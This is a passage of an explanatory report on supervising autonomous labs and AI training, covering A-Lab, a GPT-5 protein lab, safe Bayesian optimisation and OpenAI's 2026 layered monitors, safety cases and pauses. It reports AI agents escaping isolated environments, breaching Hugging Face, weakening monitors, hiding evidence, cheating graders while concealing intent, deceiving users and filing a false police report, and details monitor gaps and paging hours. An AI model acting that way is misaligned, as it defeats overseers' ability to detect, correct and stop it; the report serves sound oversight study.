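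Leeman and colleagues argue that an expert calculates how well a model fits, but also asks which known substances could have formed and whether they explain the data equally well. A missing peak may rule out the claimed compound even if it barely changes the overall score. The researchers accepted three of the 58 targets (5 per cent) as correctly made, and found earlier reports of all three.

### The reply and the correction

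Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data to support the claim that A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim explains why the software did the analysis, but it does not justify calling the results discoveries before an expert had checked them.

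In *Author Correction*, which the journal published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent. Reviewers assessed the new analysis.

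In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues withdraw the claim of novelty but don't accept the critics' success rate. The two groups differ partly because they define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. In their new analysis, Szymanski and colleagues also checked whether known substances could explain each pattern, the test the critics had found missing.

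A-Lab's work lacked expert review mainly at the interpretation stage, which was a poor place to save human time. The lab completed one experiment about every 69 minutes. An expert working eight hours a day for the 17 days could have spent 23 minutes on each of the 353 results, or more than three hours on each of the 40 reported successes. Reviewing only the successes would have protected the published claims, although it would have missed targets that A-Lab had made but its software had failed to recognise.

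Misinterpreting a result can also affect which experiments the laboratory runs next. If A-Lab wrongly identifies a product as its target, it stops looking for a better recipe. It also records the reactions it observes and uses them to predict the products of other recipes, so that it can skip some of them. This can cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 per cent, but a misread reaction could rule out a recipe that would have worked. The later manual analysis could not prevent this because it played no part in A-Lab's decisions.

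### GPT-5 in a protein laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, choose experiments to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and other chemicals, without growing living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used a fluorescent protein as the test product, so an instrument could measure the yield from the brightness of each sample.

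GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, each repeated four times, plus control samples and known amounts of the protein for comparison. Robots filled and incubated the plates and measured the light, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next design. Six rounds took six months and used 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

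The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 for the best published method. The yield rose by 27 per cent, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Smith and colleagues measured the new mixtures in small tubes but took the older figures from the earlier publication, so the methods were not tested side by side. They also tried another of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and only six gave enough product for a standard laboratory test to detect.

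It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when the model gained access to the internet, data analysis software and the paper describing the previous best method. Staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that it is hard to tell what caused the gains because these changes happened together.

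### Checks before each run

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that a program checked every plate design before the robots received it, which prevented experiments that look plausible on paper but that the robots cannot carry out. The program rejected designs that used unavailable chemicals, forbidden volumes, too few repeats or a wrong layout. Because some designs failed, the researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed.

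Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws that the checks missed. On one, GPT-5 changed a fixed buffer volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells held too much liquid. Staff then added a rule against this. On the other, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, so the wells received only glucose and ribose, which cannot produce protein. Smith and colleagues found both errors after the experiments had run. An error that only lowered the yield would have been harder to notice, so there may have been others.

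A person could have approved all 480 plates over the six months, which would have taken 80 hours at ten minutes each. They would probably have spotted a plate of plain sugar, unless hundreds of sound plates had made them careless. It is less clear whether they could have picked the better experiments. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and scored the designs. The best mixtures came from some designs with high scores and some with low scores, and costs also fell in two later rounds without any scoring.

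People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. Early in the first round, the results of repeated samples sometimes varied by more than 40 per cent. After staff changed some of the stock solutions, the variation on a typical plate was 17 per cent. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients, and staff bought those they could get and added them to the permitted list. This list matters for safety because the constraints that Smith and colleagues describe mostly concern whether the robots can run an experiment, not whether it is dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may have implications for biosecurity.

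The interpretation was easier to trust than A-Lab's because each plate included its own standard for converting brightness into an amount of protein. GPT-5's explanations were less certain. For example, it found that mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap chemical, produced more protein, and proposed that spermidine stabilises the protein-making machinery. The researchers confirmed the difference in yield but treated the explanation as plausible and untested. Mixtures with spermidine may also have differed in other ways.

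### A safety rule in place of approval

Another way to supervise such a laboratory is to give it a mathematical rule for which experiments are safe enough to run. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings with few experiments. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the result of every setting, including untried ones, and the uncertainty of each estimate. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes a search as safe if it never tests a setting whose result falls below a given limit. A popular method for this, SafeOpt, dates from 2015, and researchers have since used versions of it to tune robot controllers and electrical stimulation of the brain.

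The rule is to test a setting x only if:

μ(x) − β × σ(x) ≥ h

Here μ(x) is the model's estimate of a safety measure, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that estimate, β sets the degree of caution, and h is the safety limit. The left-hand side is a pessimistic estimate. The search must start from at least one setting that people already know is safe.

Suppose a laboratory heats a mixture in a sealed vessel. The safety measure is the pressure margin, which is how far the pressure stays below the vessel's bursting pressure. The margin must be at least 2 bar, and β is 2.

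| Temperature | Estimated margin (bar) | Uncertainty (bar) | Pessimistic estimate (bar) | Test allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 8 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| 70 °C | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| 80 °C | 5 | 2 | 1 | No |

The laboratory is not yet allowed to test 80 °C, even though the estimated margin there is well above the limit. If it tests 70 °C and the result reduces the uncertainty at 80 °C from 2 to 1 bar, the pessimistic estimate rises to 3 bar and the rule allows a test at 80 °C. As *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains, SafeOpt and similar methods look for safe tests that could add to the settings allowed in this way. This takes extra experiments, because the program has to learn which settings are dangerous as well as which work best.

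People choose the limit, the starting point, the model and the value of β in advance, so the program needs no approval for individual tests. It is similar to an agent that asks a mentor before taking unfamiliar steps, but it avoids uncertain steps instead of asking about them.

The choice of β matters more in a long series of tests. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a β of 2 leaves a 2.3 per cent chance that the true margin is below the pessimistic estimate. A laboratory that ran 353 tests, each with a pessimistic estimate exactly at the limit, would break the limit about eight times on average. The theoretical guarantees therefore use a β large enough for all the estimates to hold at once with high probability. But with a β of 4, the laboratory in the example could not yet test even 70 °C.

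Some researchers relax the rule because it is slow. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a method that can use the optimistic estimate, μ(x) + β × σ(x), instead. This helps the search reach safe settings beyond unsafe ones. But if the estimated margin is 0 bar, with an uncertainty of 2 bar and a β of 2, the optimistic estimate is 4 bar, so the relaxed rule allows the test even though the model's predicted chance of breaking the limit is 84 per cent. That risk may be tolerable if a violation wastes a sample, but not if it bursts a vessel.

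### When the safety estimate is wrong

Even the pessimistic rule is only as good as its uncertainty estimates, which depend on assumptions about measurement errors and about how similar the results at neighbouring settings should be. Suppose a second reaction starts at 78 °C and releases gas. Tests at 60 and 70 °C show a smooth trend and no sign of the second reaction, so the model may confidently predict a margin of 5 bar at 80 °C, where the vessel would in fact burst.

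The proofs for SafeOpt rule out such surprises by assuming a known upper bound on how irregular the true relationship can be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that nobody can currently ensure that methods relying on this bound are safe in practice. In numerical experiments, setting the bound too low led to significant safety violations. Many programs also replace the value of β from the proof with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee.

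*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes a method called LoSBO, whose safety depends instead on a limit to how steeply the result can change. Suppose the laboratory measures a margin of 6 bar at 70 °C, the measurement is wrong by at most 0.5 bar, and the margin falls by at most 0.3 bar per degree. At 80 °C the margin is then at least 6 − 0.5 − 3 = 2.5 bar, so the test is safe. Engineers are more likely to know this limit, from experience or physics, than the abstract bound in SafeOpt. However, the sudden release of gas at 78 °C would break this assumption too.

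The rule also protects only against dangers that the laboratory measures. If the mixture gives off a poisonous gas at 65 °C and the laboratory monitors only the pressure, the program will approve the test at 70 °C.

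## AI monitors with people on call: OpenAI's training runs in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI used AI models to monitor other AI models during training, with staff on call for the most serious alerts. In the protein laboratory, a program could check each plate design before the robots received it, but a large language model in training usually acts first, and the monitors examine its actions minutes later.

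### Too much activity for people to watch

During RL, many copies of the model work on separate tasks at the same time. Each copy can use tools, for example to run code or search files, and may work for hours before an automatic grader scores the result.

If 1,000 copies of a model each take one action every ten seconds, they take 360,000 actions an hour. If a person needs ten seconds to check each action, the company needs 1,000 people checking without a break. Ten seconds is optimistic. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a programmer of superior skill.

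Another language model can do much of this reading. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI found that models often write openly there that they intend to cheat. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by March 2026 a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking was reviewing the reasoning and tool use of the company's internal coding agents. It sent suspicious cases to people, but only after each session had ended.

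OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents left their isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### From a first alarm to a person

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system where detectors that need little compute examine all monitored activity and pass anything suspicious to slower ones that need more compute. The company gave more detail on 29 October. NDTV Profit describes four layers.

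The first consists of activation probes. A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that checks these activations for worrying patterns. OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. According to Diario TI (2026), the company is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also forwards a random 5 per cent of the activity they classify as harmless. If the probes miss all 20 instances of some kind of misbehaviour, there is a 64 per cent chance that this random sample includes at least one of them.

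In the second layer, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. The reviewing model has the same context that the agent had when it acted.

If this reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check what the task was for, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI's security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, while separate alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

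For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the conversation with evidence from outside it, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents. An agent's own account may leave out a connection that the network log shows. The security investigator then decides whether to page the people on call.

OpenAI sends all activity from RL training of its most capable models straight to the reviewing model, bypassing the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this activity to be a useful filter. The reviewing model checks an agent at the end of each turn, when the agent stops and hands back control. It also checks whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least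 every 30 minutes.

Several layers are necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a day of training leads to a million checks, ten of which concern real misbehaviour. If the reviewing model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless cases, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the investigator dismisses 99 per cent of these and the comparison with outside records dismisses 90 per cent of the rest, people receive ten false alarms a day. But each layer can also dismiss real cases. If each passes on 90 per cent of the real cases it receives, about seven of the ten reach a person.

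### Coverage, and the hours when nobody is on call

Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on its most advanced training runs. It did not monitor every training run or evaluation that involved tools. Outside reviewers estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable qualified for review, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

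In August, OpenAI required the new system for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that it thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use with tools. Diario TI reports that by the end of October the system covered every RL run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It also covered most work with models above the level of GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

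Monitoring an activity does not mean that someone is available to respond to an alert about it. False alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping paging switched on around the clock for everything, so the arrangements differ:

| Activity | First automated check | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| RL training of the most capable models | Reviewing model | At any hour |
| Evaluations and most other monitored work | Probes | During working hours |
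| Internal use of Codex | Reviewing model | Paging is switched off |

This spares people alarms that might wear down their attention, as in the model of reviewer fatigue. But if working hours end at six on Friday evening and resume at nine on Monday morning, an alert about an evaluation could wait 63 hours for a response. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

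Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, found several gaps in the system as it stood before the expansion. CNA reports that the researchers have not verified OpenAI's fixes.

### Time and computing power

In August, OpenAI set a target of 30 minutes between the monitors' first detection of worrying activity and an alert. If the activity appears to violate a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Under these targets, a dangerous run could continue for an hour after the monitors first detected a problem.

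Paging is somewhat faster in the October account, where a page typically arrives within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job.

The total delay also depends on how often the monitors check the run. Suppose OpenAI achieves its aim of a check every 30 minutes, and an agent does something dangerous just after one of them. The next check is 30 minutes away, paging the staff takes up to 15 minutes, and the staff may use the full 30 minutes they are allowed. Even if the checks themselves take no time, 75 minutes may pass before anyone pauses the run. In that time, an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 450 more actions.

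This is acceptable when harm builds up over many hours, but it cannot prevent a single destructive act, such as deleting a database. Other safeguards must make such acts impossible or harmless. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage how the model will behave. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also concluded from the July incident that isolation alone is not enough.

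OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing used to generate a model's output. If 1,000 chips generate the output in a training run, monitoring requires about 200 more, or about 20 per cent more time on the same chips. The effect on a whole run is smaller, because training also uses computing power to update the network. OpenAI notes that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

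Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring, as quoted by thezvi. OpenAI has saved human attention by using more computing power, which is easier to expand. Under the human-time formula, a person would have to review a share of all the actions, but here the hours of human work depend mostly on how many alerts reach a person and how long each investigation takes.

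### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI reports that the July incident happened during cybersecurity evaluations and was mainly the work of an internal research model with reduced safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day hack in which the agents coordinated their work. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not active in those evaluations, so the incident revealed a gap in coverage but not whether the monitors would have recognised the danger.

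OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The test is also easy in one respect, because OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after studying the same incident. The system could do well on this test and still miss a different incident.

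The replay also measures the time to an alert, not to a response. The July incident began in evaluations, for which the October arrangements allow paging only during working hours. An alert on a Friday evening could have waited until Monday, using up the 30-hour lead. An automatic pause would have avoided this delay, but only if the alert was of the critical kind that triggers one.

### A live case in September

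The September case is better evidence because it happened during a real training run. A model found a way to reach the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. As Business Today points out, this let the team investigate while the run was under way. OpenAI then paused RL training of its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

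The 18 minutes compare well with the company's targets, although these figures do not all measure the same interval:

| Case | Time to the alert | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| August target | 30 minutes from the monitors' first detection | Up to 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause |
| Replay of the July incident | About 30 minutes from the first escape | Not tested |
| September training run | Within 15 minutes of the breach | Review began after 3 minutes |

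One success does not show how often the monitors fail, because if they miss an incident, OpenAI may have no alert to time and nothing to report. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It says that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, partly because it had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. But Diario TI found no detection rates in the October post. Outsiders can therefore compare the system's coverage and response time with those of other methods, but not the share of dangerous acts it misses.

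OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. The company also tracks how the number of alerts changes during a training run. A rise can point to a new kind of behaviour, even when no single alert is serious enough to wake anyone.

### Judging whole sequences

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, an agent that runs out of disk space might delete an old backup. This is sensible, and a monitor that checks each action separately will allow it. But if the agent deletes a backup every time it runs out of space, it may eventually delete the last one. A monitor can detect this danger only if it has information about the earlier deletions.

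OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems, but it also kept trying after meeting a restriction, when earlier models would have given up. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that examines its trajectory (the full sequence of its steps). The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

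Sequences also provide more evidence of what an agent is trying to do. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is working towards something forbidden, and each of its steps is 1.5 times as likely to come from such an agent as from a harmless one. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, the odds after n steps are:

odds of a forbidden aim = 1/9,999 × 1.5ⁿ

After one step, the probability has risen only from 0.01 to 0.015 per cent, which is too low to justify an alarm. After 20 steps it is about 25 per cent, which is high enough to justify an investigation. A monitor that judged each step separately would miss this rise because it would not carry evidence from one step to the next.

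OpenAI tested the trajectory monitor by rerunning a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. The reruns did not exactly reproduce the original runs, because a model may behave differently each time.

OpenAI had also used the observed failures to write new tests and improve the model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, objects that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. This is a fair objection to relying on such patches alone. Having the monitor judge the whole trajectory is more general than adding a rule against one trick, but the monitor could still misjudge an unfamiliar plan.

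The layered system only partly applies the principle. The reviewing model reads recent activity, and the investigator reads the full history only after the reviewer flags something. A problem that becomes visible only over several context windows, or in the combined work of several agents, may therefore never reach the investigator. OpenAI's alignment reviewers compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns, but those reports also start from activity the system has already flagged.

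### Why graders do not see the reasoning

The monitors read the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI does not want its automatic graders to do so. Graders set the reward, so if they penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving that intention out of its reasoning.

Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult task succeeds 30 per cent of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does. Cheating always produces a result that looks correct. In one version of the training, the grader sees only the result. In the other, it also reads the reasoning and gives no reward if the model admits to cheating.

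| What the model does | Average reward, grader sees only the result | Average reward, grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing so | 1 | 1 |

Both graders reward cheating, but only the one that reads the reasoning gives the model an incentive to hide its intentions. When OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in its 2025 research, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models concealed their intentions. The company therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Its September 2026 guidelines likewise recommend that automated graders not see the step-by-step reasoning, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

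An alert from a monitor could have the same effect if it changed the reward. When a training example triggers an alert, OpenAI leaves its reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. If OpenAI removed such examples, the only cheating left for the model to learn from would be what the monitors had missed. The monitoring runs asynchronously, so training continues during investigations.

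This is close to what Orseau and Armstrong wanted from safe interruption, where an overseer can step in without changing what the agent learns to prefer. The Atari overseers, by contrast, penalised every blocked move. But under OpenAI's approach, a model keeps the reward for cheating even when a monitor has caught it, so training may reinforce the cheating. The remedy has to come from better tasks and graders. In the example, a grader that examined the model's actions could detect the cheating and give it no reward, whether or not the model had admitted to it. The September guidelines therefore recommend cleaning up the training data and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

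Training may still put some indirect pressure on the model to conceal misbehaviour, because OpenAI uses the monitors' alerts when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. If engineers kept modifying a run until the alerts stopped, the resulting model might simply be better at hiding its misbehaviour. A few such decisions would probably have much less influence than a penalty applied to every training example.

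### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Reading the chain of thought helps only if it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that plans to cheat is more monitorable if it writes the plan in its chain of thought.

Models can become harder to monitor as they improve. Diario TI reports OpenAI's view that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report on Astra, which acknowledges that monitorability has decreased. The safety report treats the model's own alignment as the main protection in widespread public use, and monitoring as an additional one. OpenAI cannot yet rely on alignment in the same way during training, so losing monitorability may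 matter more there.

A monitor can also miss a bad action when honest-looking reasoning makes the action seem justified. Diario TI (2026) describes METR's analysis of an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, in which the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it did not. This is only one incident, but it is a reason to judge the actions separately as well. Monitoring the reasoning is still useful because it can reveal a plan before the actions do.

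The monitors also need protection. Two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during routine coding work in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Delayed review at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, with data up to 15 July, describes a slower approach, in which an automated system reads transcripts of internal use after the sessions have ended. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. Another monitor searches the training data for signs of cheating. Anthropic says it does not train its models against this monitor, for much the same reason that OpenAI leaves its rewards unchanged.

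Anthropic says its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but Diario TI found no percentages. The company reviewed only a random 0.2 per cent of some traffic. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models gained access to real systems without permission.

At that rate, a single incident has a one in 500 chance of review. A type of misbehaviour would have to occur about 350 times for reviewers to have a 50 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. With OpenAI's 5 per cent sample, it would have to occur 14 times. OpenAI uses that sample only to check activity that its probes have already cleared.

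Delay limits what people can do even when the monitors find something. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's report and noted that human review came days after the event. It concluded that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. In one case, a model sent a false report to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

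OpenAI's 15-minute figure comes from the training of its most advanced models, where it keeps people on call at all hours, so the comparison is not quite fair. OpenAI's internal use of Codex is closer to what Anthropic was reviewing, and OpenAI has switched off paging there. Delayed review can still help a company correct its next model or repair a faulty test, and it lets a monitor read a complete transcript before judging it.

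Google DeepMind, which published its own plan in June, proposes to measure monitoring by coverage, ability to detect problems and response time. A prototype there reviewed about a million tasks after coding agents had finished them. The company says most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive eagerness, not hostile intent. An overeager agent can still delete the wrong files, so a reviewer cannot dismiss an alert just because the agent meant no harm.

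## People who decide whether a training run may start or continue

Monitors watch what each agent does, but people still have to decide whether a training run should start and whether it should continue after something goes wrong. They decide only a few times per run, so they can spend days on each decision. Checking every action in a large run could occupy 1,000 people continuously, whereas ten people each spending a 40-hour week on the decision to start would take only 400 hours. But they judge the run from documents and test results, so one misleading result can affect everything the model does afterward.

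A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for both developing and releasing the most capable AI systems, and counted training as part of development. OpenAI applied the idea to RL in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines it published at the end of September 2026, about a week after one of its models reached the internet during training.

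### The evidence OpenAI asks for

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a team must write a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before a frontier RL run starts or continues. The Chinese financial journalist 卜 describes the guidelines in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

On alignment, the team has to show that training is unlikely to reward bad behaviour. AI agents and people review the training tasks and fix any that a model can score well on by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends specific blocking thresholds for this. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten, the rate measured in tests will be 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

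OpenAI recommends testing containment by having saved versions of the model from the training run attack the isolated environment, so that engineers can close any gaps the attacks reveal. Such an attack could succeed, so it needs a safety analysis first. Engineers should also test every service the model could access during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.

The team needs a monitoring system that catches most misbehaviour of known types and sets a deadline for answering urgent alerts. Records of agents' activity in RL training, evaluations and internal use must go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide evidence of their actions during the summer's incidents, which gives the company a practical reason for this rule.

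A misaligned model can also affect other models, for example if engineers have used it to write training data or grade answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants teams to be able to trace all such uses so they can undo the effects.

### Dissent, vetoes and automatic pauses

Once the safety case is ready, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Giving one person the job of disagreeing means that objections do not depend on someone volunteering them.

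The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it one time in eight. But three vetoes are hardly better than one if the leaders all rely on the same misleading test result.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leadership can therefore overrule a safety objection. An individual veto is stronger because it lets one person stop a run even if everyone else wants to go ahead.

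The leader of a training run is also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance review. This rewards careful work but could tempt a leader to play down an incident. An independent dissent report and records that can't be edited make that harder.

The September guidelines build on August's 30-minute limit for clearing alerts. They add that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. This helps when nobody is there to respond, but not when someone acknowledges the alert and then does nothing. A newly discovered problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a security hole, should also trigger a prepared plan for pausing every run it affects.

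After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by experiment, for instance by repeating part of the training with one component removed. Employees can apply to see the original records and samples of the misaligned model's output. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and, once the investigation is over, publish its findings, a review of what went wrong and the improvements it has made. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also count any attempt at harm as an incident, even if the safeguards stop it. Failed attempts are useful evidence because they are likely to outnumber successful ones.

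### What is in force

The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. In September, OpenAI said the recommendations were being put into practice and could change. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it did not yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

By November, part of this had become a requirement. OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. It is less clear how much evidence OpenAI requires for approval, or whether every case goes through a dissent report and individual vetoes. The board committee's role is also loosely defined, since OpenAI says only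 that its decisions "may be" subject to the committee's oversight.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies had already stopped or delayed training several times before these procedures existed in full. Each pause had a limited scope.

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | Outside the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Output from frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied by job | Other research jobs |
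| OpenAI, August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other training, and models already released |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, by 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Less capable models, and work without tools |
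| Anthropic, by 1 December | Pre-training of new frontier models | Six weeks | RL training and use of existing models |

The July pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume. During the two-week pause in August, it tested and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Many jobs that used Astra remained paused afterward because they did not yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. This makes sense because stopping safety research would delay the evidence needed to end the pause.

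OpenAI held back its largest run for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It lifted the hold on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Discovering a problem in a small run costs less, but a model may behave differently after more training.

Anthropic at first seemed less inclined to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity evaluations. The two statements are compatible, because a company can suspend the riskiest tasks and keep training the same model on others.

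The September pause began with the training run in which a model had reached the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, although detection and the start of human review together took 18 minutes.

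OpenAI then extended the pause to other tool-use work involving its most capable models. The Press Trust of India dated the original breach to 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days.

In a separate decision in the same period, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had deceived users about what it had done and gone ahead without permission. The cancellation did not end the model's development. The company hopes to train the same base model further with RL, so the people who refused the release must still decide whether the next training run is safe.

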